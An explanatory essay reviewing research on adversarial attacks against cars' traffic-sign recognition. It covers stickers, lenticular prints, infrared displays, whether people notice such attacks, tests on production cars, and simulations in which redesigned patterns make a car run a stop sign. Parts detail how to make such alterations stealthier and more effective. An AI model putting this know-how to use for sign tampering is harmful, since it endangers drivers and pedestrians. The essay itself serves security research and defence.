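Patterns that mislead a moving car's detector are usually large enough for people to see. People can still miss a change to a sign if it is too faint to see, looks innocent, appears only from certain angles, or uses light that cameras record but people cannot see. The evidence on how models respond to each kind of change is fairly good, but the evidence on whether people notice is more limited. Most of it comes from volunteers judging pictures, who usually have more time than a driver and know they are taking part in a test.

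### Too faint to see

Researchers often set a pixel budget, which limits how much each pixel value may change. In the fast gradient sign method, this budget is ε. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 2 is under 1 per cent of the range, and a budget of 16 is about 6 per cent.

Other researchers limit the total change, but changes with similar totals can differ greatly in how visible they are. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32×32 image by 2 levels adds up to 6,144 levels, and turning eight black pixels white adds up to almost the same. Most people would miss the slight shift across the whole image, but eight white dots on a dark background are easy to see. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used the total change to measure visibility in *DARTS*, but they call the choice of measure an open question and recommend studies of human viewers to settle it.

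These budgets describe image files, and a pattern that faint rarely survives on a real sign, because ink and glare mask it and its fine details blur together at a distance. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), a shorter paper, the same team altered images of 1,000 traffic signs with a standard method that looks for the smallest change that will fool a classifier. The altered images fooled the team's classifier 96 per cent of the time, but about 90 per cent of the successful ones stopped working after random changes in angle, brightness and size. When the team built those variations into the calculation, only 3.6 per cent stopped working. They also set a minimum size for the alteration, because very small ones can disappear in printing and filming.

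People can usually see a pattern that is strong enough for the camera to pick up. If a 30-inch stop sign is 32 pixels wide in the image at 20 metres, each pixel covers about 24 millimetres of the sign. At that distance, a person with normal eyesight can make out details of about 6 millimetres, so they can see any blotch that fills a pixel, as long as it stands out in colour or brightness. A sharper camera narrows the gap between what it and a person can make out, because each pixel covers less of the sign.

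Faint changes might also sway people who don't consciously notice them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In one of the experiments, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. For example, the team altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. People could take as long as they liked. When no pixel was changed by more than 2 levels on a 0-to-255 scale, they chose the copy the team predicted in 52 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A neural network that the team had not used to calculate the changes chose it in 85.3 per cent.

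The effect on people grew with the pixel budget, so it was probably real, but it appeared only because the question gave them little other basis for an answer. When people had to say what a picture showed, they made few errors even with a budget of 16. In another experiment, 38 people saw pictures briefly, which is closer to a driver's glance. With a budget of 32, their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the same pattern turned upside down. The pattern may have caused some of that increase by covering important details. None of the experiments used traffic signs, and the results give little reason to think that a faint pattern would stop a driver from reading the word "STOP".

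### Plain to see but innocent-looking

The 2017 attack with black and white stickers relied on drivers ignoring graffiti. Besides altering real traffic signs, Sitawarin and colleagues altered company logos until a classifier read them as signs. Their software normally rejected logos because the classifier was unsure about them. In one example, the classifier read an unaltered logo as a "bicycles crossing" sign with 59 per cent confidence and the altered version as a stop sign with 100 per cent confidence. The researchers also added shapes or words to blank coloured discs, and the classifier read one disc with the words "Hello, World" as a stop sign.

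The team printed two examples of each type as 30-inch posters and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at 16 kilometres an hour. The classifier gave the intended answer in 52.5 per cent of the frames in which the software found a logo and 96.5 per cent of those in which it found a disc. Changes to the logos had to stay small, while the discs could use any colours inside the chosen shape. This may explain part of the difference, though Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that one of the logos had a harder sign to imitate. They judged that the changes blended into the logos but did not ask any viewers.

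An attacker can also confine the change to the rim of a real sign. *The Outline of Deception* describes a narrow strip that follows the sign's edge and leaves the number or symbol in the middle untouched, since drivers look there first. The strip covers less than a tenth of the image on average. The method penalises colours that differ from their surroundings by more than 12 on a scale designed to match human sight. The paper's guide to this scale describes differences of 10 to 49 as "clearly noticeable", so by this standard the strip's colour can be visibly different, although the strip may still look like part of the border.

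The paper measured how well the strip was hidden using formulas that compare images, which can be misleading. On structural similarity, where 1 means two images are identical, the edge strip scored 0.929 and a square patch on the sign scored 0.959, although the paper describes ordinary patches as conspicuous. The patch scored well because it was small and left the rest of the picture unchanged, but a person would probably notice it sooner than a slightly discoloured rim.

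Ma and colleagues showed 121 participants ordinary signs and images made by several appearing attacks, including their own method, DiffSign. They asked whether each image contained a real sign of the type in question and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. An older method, NDD, also uses an image generator, and its pictures come with or without the word "STOP". The last column of the table shows how often the images passed for stop signs in simulated scenes.

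| Image | People who saw a real sign | People who thought it likely in daily life | Average success on eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | no figure | no figure |
| NDD without "STOP" | 26% | 18% | 15.3% |
| NDD with "STOP" | 68% | 63% | 45.8% |
| 2019 poster by Zhao and colleagues | 21% | 12% | 17.0% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% | 82.7% |

By Ma and colleagues' standard, an attack should fool only the machine, so the NDD attack fails because 68 per cent of participants took its images for real signs. But a convincing fake may attract less suspicion than a strange picture. Human drivers would stop at it too, but that would be a problem only for an attacker who wanted to affect driverless cars alone.

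DiffSign's images looked more like something other than a sign, partly because they include subjects such as pandas, but fewer than half the participants thought the images likely to appear in daily life. Participants were also looking straight at each picture, so the study cannot show how many people would notice one from a moving car.

In a second test, Ma and colleagues removed one feature of a stop sign at a time and asked 100 people whether they still saw a stop sign. Only 19 per cent did without the lettering, compared with 28 per cent without the usual colour and 35 per cent without the usual shape. The images without lettering still fooled the detector 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those without the shape. The team concluded that people rely most on text, and detectors more on shape and colour. The test used only three images for each missing feature, so the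 ranking is tentative, but the results suggest why people can still read a stop sign whose red area has changed completely, as long as the white letters remain.

### Signs that change with the angle

Lenticular prints show different images from different directions, like postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them. The maker cuts two pictures into thin strips, alternates them, and covers them with a sheet of narrow lenses that makes each picture visible from a different range of angles. Sitawarin and colleagues proposed using this to show a driver one sign and the car's camera another. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, because the camera photographs a clear sign and the model reads it correctly.

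The team made three such signs. The first switched between a 60 speed limit and "no passing", the second between "turn left" and the speed limit, and the third between "turn left" and "turn right". They stuck the signs to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away, at angles of 8, 25 and 33 degrees. The classifier identified the visible sign with full confidence each time. All three signs changed between 8 and 25 degrees and stayed the same between 25 and 33. This matched the team's calculation that the two viewpoints must be between 12.5 and 25 degrees apart with their lenses.

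That condition is hard to meet inside a car. If the camera is a metre from the driver's eyes, the angle between their lines of sight is less than 4 degrees when the sign is 15 metres away. It reaches 12.5 degrees only about 4.5 metres from the sign, far too late to brake from 30 miles an hour. For the angle to be 12.5 degrees at 15 metres, the camera would have to be 3.3 metres from the driver's eyes. Lenses that switch over a smaller angle would make the condition easier to meet, but the picture might then also change for the driver as the car approached.

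The trick could work better on someone standing near the sign. An inspector two metres away, with eyes a metre below the centre of the sign, looks up at about 27 degrees. For a car's camera at the same height but 20 metres away, the angle is about 3 degrees. The 24-degree difference is within the team's range, so the inspector could see a correct sign while the camera and the driver both saw a false one. A driverless taxi could then obey the false sign without anyone objecting, because nobody is at the wheel.

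### Light that cameras record and people do not see

An attacker can also change how a sign looks without touching it. *The Outline of Deception* lists earlier research that used shadows, reflected light, projectors, neon light and lasers. These attacks can work from a distance and leave no trace, but many need special equipment and the right lighting. People can see most of them, though they may not notice a shadow or a reflection because both fall on signs every day. A shadow also moves with the sun, so one placed by an attacker stays in the right position for only a limited time.

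A light that flickers fast enough looks steady to a person, but when it shines on a sign, it may put stripes across a camera's picture. Many cameras record an image row by row, so they may capture some rows while the light is bright and others while it is dim. A long exposure weakens the stripes, because every row then collects light over several flickers.

Changes made to a sign with infrared light can be invisible to people but visible to a car's camera. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, but typical camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres. The camera has no separate colour for this light, so it appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. Many cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but some makers of driver-assistance systems use cameras that are sensitive to it because it improves night vision.

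In June 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Munich published *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, which tests an infrared display placed in front of a sign. The display's spinning arms trace a pattern and move too quickly for the eye to follow, like the rotating displays that shops use for advertising. A camera without an infrared filter records the whole pattern if its exposure is long enough. The researchers tested a stop sign and a German 30-kilometre-an-hour sign on 12 models at distances of 5 to 20 metres. They counted any wrong answer from a model as a successful attack.

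| Distance from the stop sign | Models, out of 12, that misread it in most frames |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 |
| 10 m | 7 |
| 15 m | 10 |
| 20 m | 10 |

These figures are for a full circle of light. The two models the researchers used to choose its position mostly reported a "no vehicles" sign, which in Germany is a white disc with a red rim. A bright circle in the middle of a red sign looks rather similar. Both models read every image of the stop sign correctly when the display was spinning with its lights off, so the unlit device did not cause their errors. However, one of the ten models fooled at 15 and 20 metres also made mistakes with the lights off. Faster R-CNN was not fooled by the circle at any distance.

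The researchers also drove towards the speed-limit sign five times in an indoor car park at up to 10 kilometres an hour, using a smaller display. Across the five runs, the most vulnerable of seven models misread the sign in 74 to 98 per cent of frames, and the most resistant in 23 to 60 per cent. The attack does not work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole pattern. When the researchers added an infrared filter to the same camera, both models they tested read every image correctly.

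The attack is said to be invisible because of the light's wavelength, but a person might still notice the device. It looks almost transparent when it spins, though someone standing close could see its mounting or hear the motor. The attack also leaves evidence that stickers do not, because the car's video would show a bright magenta glow on the sign even if witnesses had seen nothing unusual.

### Could a person guess what the machine sees?

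Someone who notices a strange mark on a sign would still have to realise that it could mislead a car. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people can predict a machine's mistakes. In their first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 abstract images that a neural network had labelled as familiar objects. Given the network's label and a random one for each image, they chose the network's 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

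In another experiment, closer to the case of an altered sign, Zhou and Firestone showed 200 people handwritten digits that a network had misread after some pixels were altered, and asked them to identify the network's wrong answer. They reported that 89 per cent of participants did better than chance. They compared this type of attack to changing a 45-mile-an-hour sign so that a car reads it as 75.

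That result is weaker than it sounds, because a participant could beat chance by a single correct answer. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people had picked the network's digit only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. In a further experiment, participants chose from 48 labels for each abstract image, and Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90 per cent of them beat chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by the same measure, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have appeared to agree with the machine.

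People's agreement with the network also depended on which wrong answers they were offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the abstract images, which the network had classified with more than 99 per cent confidence, with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 50 per cent of the time. When all four labels named objects that shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

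People can sometimes guess a machine's error from a visible resemblance, but they are poor at it without one. Even the 74 per cent figure came from people who knew there was an error to find. A driver who sees black and white rectangles on a stop sign has no such warning, no list of answers to choose from, and little reason to think of a speed limit.

### What an attacker gives up for stealth

Hiding a change usually makes it weaker. In the simple linear model of a classifier, a change of 8 levels across the whole sign lowered the "stop" score by 0.96. If the attacker can alter only a tenth of the sign, such as a strip along the edge, the same change lowers the score by about 0.1. To lower it by 0.96 again, the attacker would have to change each value in the strip by 80 levels, nearly a third of the range from black to white, which people could easily see.

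Experiments show the same trade-off. In *The Outline of Deception*, a wider edge strip fooled the classifier more often but covered more of the sign. The researchers chose a strip whose width was 4 per cent of the image's shorter side. On small printed signs, it fooled the model they had calculated it for 78 per cent of the time, but three other models only 43 to 52 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues tested full-size stop signs and found that fainter versions of their patterns worked far less often.

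In the study by Ma and colleagues, adding the word "STOP" made the NDD images three times as effective on detectors, but most people then saw a stop sign too. DiffSign partly avoids this trade-off. It fooled the detectors far more often than NDD and looked less like a sign to people, so a better search can make an attack both more effective and harder to notice, at least compared with an older method. Infrared attacks avoid most of the trade-off, but they work only in dim conditions and on cameras without an infrared filter.

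### Who would be looking?

A driver at 30 miles an hour covers the last 25 metres before a sign in less than two seconds, and only needs to read the sign, not inspect it. In a car with driver assistance, a driver who reads the sign and stops can correct the car's error without noticing any stickers. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no reason to watch for signs, and is more likely to notice that the taxi failed to stop than that the sign was altered. At a quiet junction at night, there may be nobody else to see the sign.

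A road inspector has more time than a driver and a reason to look closely. Inspectors don't need to know anything about neural networks to have stickers removed, since signs should be clean. Stickers that look too innocent to raise suspicion can therefore still be removed in routine cleaning. An infrared display that is off during the day would escape removal unless the inspector spotted the device.

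How long an altered sign lasts depends more on the few people who report it than on what most people notice. If 1,000 people pass a sign each day and one in 10,000 reports the stickers, the road authority will receive a report every ten days on average. If only one in a million reports them, the average wait is almost three years. A survey of 121 people cannot distinguish between these cases. A long wait matters less to an attacker who wants to affect one particular car, because the stickers need to last only until that car arrives.

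A road authority could measure how often people report altered signs by using patterns that look adversarial but do not fool cars. Veerabadran and colleagues made comparison images this way by flipping the calculated pattern, which kept its general appearance but removed most of its effect on neural networks. The authority could randomly assign signs to receive flipped sticker patterns, ordinary stickers, or no stickers. It would first have to check that people and several sign-recognition systems could still read all the signs correctly. It could then count the days until someone reported or cleaned each sign.

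If the calculated patterns lasted as long as the ordinary stickers, this would support an assumption that Evtimov and colleagues made in 2017 but did not test. Researchers could also stop drivers further along the road and ask what they had seen on the sign. If none of 300 drivers mentioned the pattern, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 100 notice it. They would need a separate count for inspectors on their normal rounds, because one inspector who looks closely can end an attack that thousands of drivers have missed.

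## Do altered signs work on cars as sold?

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far on detectors they could download and inspect. The system in a car as sold is closed, so an outsider can put a sign beside the road and watch the dashboard but cannot see the model's output for each frame. Results on production cars vary widely. One altered stop sign worked every time on one car and never on another, and false signs have so far succeeded much more often than attempts to hide real ones.

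### Early tests on older hardware

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, tested altered speed-limit signs on one unnamed car. They had calculated about 1,500 signs, too many to print, so they first displayed them on a television. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side, then ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to calculate the signs. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90 per cent of the views from which it could recognise the ordinary sign. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up among ordinary signs on a test track in the Negev desert.

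The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour while the team recorded the output of its sign-recognition system. Around 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. Some produced the false speed limit the team intended. Others froze the system for about a minute. The team could not explain the freezes but counted them as successes.

The 40 per cent success rate is for signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so a sign picked at random from the 1,500 would probably have done worse. However, the team counted an attack as a failure when the car showed no speed limit, which later studies of hiding attacks count as a success.

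*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes the best-known early test, which used a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both from 2016. These cars read signs with a Mobileye camera that used the EyeQ3 chip. Four stickers made the camera read a 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would fail, and it still worked with a single two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle of the 3.

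Cruise control on these cars could take its speed from the sign. When the driver double-tapped the lever to switch it on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", which goes further than McAfee's own account.

It is debatable whether the tape was an adversarial alteration. A Mobileye spokesperson told the magazine that a person would also read the sign as 85. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had changed it, but that does not establish what number they read. A vandal could also add such a strip without any calculation, which makes the attack easier to carry out but weakens it as evidence about calculated patterns.

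Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear vulnerable in very limited tests, and by then new Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

Other early tests fooled production systems without altering a real sign. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a drone that projected a false speed-limit sign onto a building. A Mobileye warning system in a Renault Captur then notified the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 kilometres an hour. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), researchers hid a stop sign from a Tesla Model X by putting a red patch on its front camera, an attack that requires physical access to the car.

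### Four cars on a car-park roof

In 2024 Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of altered signs on production cars, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the makers not to reveal which model they left out or which car gave which result. The car they call C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both.

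The team tried hiding attacks from three earlier papers. The first was the 2017 sticker method, as Eykholt and colleagues adapted it to detectors in 2018. The second was a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues. The third, FTE, came from a 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues, who had reported success against one unnamed production car. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues consulted the original researchers, rebuilt the attacks and tested them on research models. Two closely matched their published success rates, and the 2019 method did better, at 84.5 per cent instead of 60.5.

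The team calculated three attacks for a stop sign and a 25-mile-an-hour sign, using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They did not know the carmakers' models, so every test was a transfer attack. They had five pairings of a car with a sign it could recognise, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pairing.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car made three runs for each combination, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving towards it at 5 miles an hour, the car park's speed limit. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit as it passed the sign.

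Only 2 of the 30 combinations succeeded. Both targeted C2's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs. One was the sticker method calculated on Faster R-CNN, and the other was the 2019 method calculated on YOLO v5. Neither method worked when the surrogate models were swapped. C2 displayed the correct speed limit in every attack on the speed-limit sign.

This gives an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks. The earlier figures also predicted poorly which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, but fooled no cars, while the sticker method fooled a car despite having the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent.

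Three runs are too few to rule out an attack on a particular car. A sign that works on six approaches in ten will still fail on all three runs about one time in 16. But bad luck can hardly explain all 84 failed runs, and the camera had many opportunities to detect the sign in each. Maps cannot explain the failures either, because no map showed temporary signs on a car-park roof.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because they counted every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one car model can represent a whole brand.

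### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the team found that some cars use spatial memorization, which means they keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds. C1 did not keep the sign in memory in any run.

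A car with this design needs to detect a real sign only once, so a hiding attack has to work for almost the whole approach. The same memory helps an appearing attack, because the car keeps displaying a false sign that its model detected only briefly.

Memory alone does not explain the results on the roof. C1 resisted all six attacks without it, and the only car that failed, C2, had it. The patterns probably did not transfer to C1's model. The tests do not show whether C3 and C4 resisted because the patterns transferred poorly or because their memory worked well. The two successes against C2 were strong, since that car could remember a sign shown for one second.

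### The arithmetic of a single detection

Researchers usually report the average share of frames in which an attack fools the model. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the chance that it succeeds over a whole approach. Suppose a car can detect an ordinary sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and has to see the sign for a time t to memorise it. It covers a distance vt in that time, so the approach contains

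m = d/(vt)

moments at which the car could memorise the sign. Let x be the chance that the attack succeeds at any one moment, and suppose for now that the moments are independent. A hiding attack has to succeed at all m moments, so its chance of success is

x · x · … · x = x^m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every moment. The chance of that is (1 − x)^m, so its chance of success is

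1 − (1 − x)^m.

A driver can usually see a sign for at least two to five seconds, so the team treats values of m from 2 to 5 as realistic. The table shows the results for five moments.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

An attack that fools the model half the time would score 50 per cent on the older measure, whether it hides a sign or makes a false one appear. Over a car's whole approach, however, the hiding attack almost always fails and the appearing attack almost always succeeds. To succeed on half of all approaches, a hiding attack must fool the model 87 per cent of the time, while an appearing attack needs to do so only 13 per cent of the time.

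For equal x, hiding is never the easier of the two. Because x lies between 0 and 1, x^m is at most x, and (1 − x)^m is at most 1 − x. Adding these gives x^m + (1 − x)^m ≤ 1, so x^m ≤ 1 − (1 − x)^m.

In practice x changes with distance. The team therefore divides the approach into n equal stretches, measures the success rate f in each, and replaces x^m with the product

f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n).

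If the car nearly always detects the sign in one stretch, the factor for that stretch is close to zero, and so is the product. An average over the frames would hide this weakness in the attack.

The assumption of independence exaggerates the contrast. The stickers stay the same throughout an approach and the light hardly changes, so a pattern that fools the model at 20 metres will probably fool it at 18. If all the moments succeeded or failed together, an attack with an x of 50 per cent would hide the sign on half of all approaches instead of 3.1 per cent. The tests on the roof were closer to this pattern, since every combination worked either three times or never.

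The formula also suggests that driving slowly made the signs harder to hide. A car that can detect a sign from 30 metres has about 13 seconds to do so at 5 miles an hour, but little more than two at 30. If it needs one second to memorise the sign and the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 25 per cent at 5 miles an hour and 81 per cent at 30. Some of the signs that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road, where cars drive faster.

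### Why the sticker method fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away, with each attack calculated for the detector it was tested on. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour and over memorising times from a twentieth of a second to one second. The sticker method hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but would hide it for a whole approach only 6.6 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were 47.5 and 5.2 per cent for FTE, and 87.1 and 45.1 per cent for the 2019 method.

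The sticker method had an even weaker effect than the first figure suggests. The same frame-by-frame results appear in the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who also filmed an unaltered stop sign.

| Distance | Frames in which YOLO v2 missed the sign with stickers | Frames in which it missed the unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
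| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 56.8% | 49.6% |

By the older measure, an unaltered stop sign would count as a 49.6 per cent successful attack. The stickers made a difference only within 10 metres, and most of the remaining measured success was due to YOLO v2, an old detector that cannot detect distant signs. The new measure gives the unaltered sign a score of zero because YOLO v2 always detects it in the last 10 metres.

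However, the new measure suits a system that displays signs to the driver better than one that brakes automatically. It counts a stop sign first detected at 8 metres as a failed attack, although a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop. The rebuilt 2019 attack hid the sign from YOLO v3 in more than 99 per cent of frames beyond 15 metres, but in only 56.6 per cent between 5 and 10 metres, its worst range. If the formula covers only the stretch from 30 to 15 metres at 30 miles an hour, the attack's chance of success rises from 45 per cent to at least 94 per cent. The sign would often still appear on the driver's display, but possibly too late for an automatic system to stop the car.

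Against six detectors that the attacker did not know, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1 per cent of frames on average, and for a whole approach 12.6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues regard this as consistent with their results on production cars. They also compared hiding and appearing attacks from the 2019 paper. When the attacker knew the detector, hiding looked about three times as effective as appearing, judged by the share of frames fooled. Over a whole approach, however, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent. Against unknown detectors, these success rates fell to 64.2 and 12.4 per cent.

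### False signs on two production cars

The tests on the roof covered only hiding attacks. In November 2025 Ma and colleagues reported that DiffSign, an appearing attack they made with an image generator, fooled two production systems from leading brands on 97 per cent of drives. One car displayed a false limit of 5 kilometres an hour, and the other a false "children crossing" warning. The team placed the pictures in front of the car and off to the side, and drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, the team moved the car away to clear its memory.

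| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the attack | Hide a real sign | Make a false sign appear |
| Cars | Four | Two |
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph | 5 km/h, children crossing |
| Runs | 3 per combination | 10 per arrangement |
| Result | 2 of 30 combinations worked | 97% of drives |

The two studies do not contradict each other, although one suggests that production cars are hard to fool and the other that they are easy. They share two researchers, and the earlier study predicted that appearing attacks would work better on cars with memory. By the simple formula, a pattern with a 50 per cent chance of fooling the model at each of five moments will put a false sign on the display 96.9 per cent of the time. A 97 per cent success rate on the dashboard therefore does not show that the pattern fooled the model in nearly every frame.

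The cars, sign types and calculation methods also differed, so it is unclear from the results how much of the gap comes from memory. Testing DiffSign on the four earlier cars would help. Testing a control picture with the colours and outline of a speed-limit sign but no calculated pattern would show how much the calculation contributes.

Ma and colleagues argue that a real system's memory of signs it has detected could raise a false stop sign's success rate at night from 48 to 100 per cent, but they did not test the sign on a production car. If the sign had a 48 per cent chance of success at each of five independent moments, the chance of at least one success would be 96 per cent.

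### From a missed sign to a missed stop

The production-car tests described here recorded only the sign system's output, except for McAfee's, which also recorded a brief acceleration. Evidence about braking comes from simulation, where researchers can safely let a car run a stop sign.

Wang and colleagues ran such tests in 2023, combining film of real printed signs with a simulated drive through San Francisco. The simulator supplied the stop sign's true position, and a program randomly deleted detections at the rates measured on film for each distance. The remaining detections passed through a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

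None of the five pairings of an earlier attack with a detector made the car cross the stop line. The best hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames, but the attacks hid it at the wrong distances. In this test, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres when the attack used images supplied by Zhao and colleagues. At 30 miles an hour, the tracker was therefore already following the sign when the car reached its braking point. The rebuilt version of the same attack that the group used in 2024 hid the sign in 99.2 per cent of frames at that distance, so results for one printed pattern may not hold for another made by the same method.

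The finding also depends on how hard the car can brake. The paper's stopping distance of 20 metres at 35 miles an hour implies braking at about 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car would need 36 metres. The researchers tried both rates with FTE against YOLO v5. The original attack caused no violations at the harder rate. At the gentler rate, it caused them in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another open driving system.

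The team then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. Earlier methods trained the pattern equally on all sign sizes within a range, but an approaching car records more frames in which the sign appears small. Suppose a sign is 20 pixels wide at 30 metres, 40 at 15 metres and 60 at 10 metres. The car drives 15 metres while the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels, but only 5 metres while it grows from 40 to 60, so at a constant speed it records three times as many frames in the first stretch. In general, the number of frames at width s is proportional to 1/s², and the team chose the training sizes in those proportions.

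The other change was to ignore distances that cannot affect the outcome. Once the car is too close to stop, it no longer matters whether the detector finds the sign, and beyond a certain distance the detector cannot find it. A pattern is easier to calculate if it only has to work between these limits. In one simulated comparison, a pattern trained on a narrow range of sizes hid the sign in 81 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, while one trained on a wide range hid it in 1 per cent.

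| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs with a violation, original attack | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker method, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, while each change alone raised it much less. The 10 per cent result needed an extra term that smoothed the pattern, and without it the car always stopped. Violations became more common as speed increased, because a faster car must start braking from further away, where the sign is small and easier to hide. A slow car can detect the sign late and still stop.

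This is the best evidence that an altered sign could make an automated car run a stop sign, but the attacker knew the detector, and the simulated car had neither a map nor spatial memorization. The simulation also deleted frames at random, which is unrealistic. If an attack hides 60 per cent of frames independently, a given run of six frames will all be misses only about 5 per cent of the time. Real misses tend to come in longer runs, which make it easier for a tracker to lose the sign, so the simulation may underestimate weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues did not include the redesigned attack in their 2024 tests on production cars, which covered only methods already shown to transfer.

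### Stopping a car is easier than steering it

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, with calculated patches instead of altered signs. Other researchers had entered these programs in a competition run on CARLA, an open driving simulator. Wong's team knew the driving model in each program but did not change any of its code.

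A patch on the road made all three simulated cars stop. For TCP, the team also tried a patch of random noise and one calculated without correcting for the simulator's lighting, and the car drove over both. This shows that how the patch was calculated mattered. However, the team had switched off lighting effects on the patch itself, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors.

Steering the cars off course was much harder. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's model aim left, towards oncoming traffic, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP compares the model's planned path with the next GPS point on its route and follows the GPS direction when they differ too much. When the researchers disabled this rule, the attack worked. NEAT has a similar rule, but its car kept turning correctly even with the rule disabled, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into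 steering. In at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town, GPS rules alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible.

These results support the argument that a second source of information can protect a car when its model makes an error, as a map might when a stop sign is hidden. But it protects only against errors that the second source has the information to correct. The GPS route showed which way to turn but not whether the road ahead was clear, so it could not prevent a needless stop.

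In another CARLA simulation, Ma and colleagues found that false stop signs can also cause needless stops. Their sign stopped the car in all ten runs, while three earlier versions, including the 2019 poster, never did. The detector recognised the 2019 poster only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. An appearing attack therefore has to succeed for more than a moment, and early enough for the planner to respond.

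### What remains untested

The largest gap is that none of these studies put an altered sign in front of a driverless taxi. The four cars on the roof were driver-assistance models, and most carmakers' websites and manuals mention only a camera as the source for sign recognition. A driverless taxi may have better detectors, several cameras and a map of permanent signs, so an attack that fooled C2 might not fool it. But the 28 failed combinations are not evidence that a taxi is safe, because they were transfer attacks on other companies' models.

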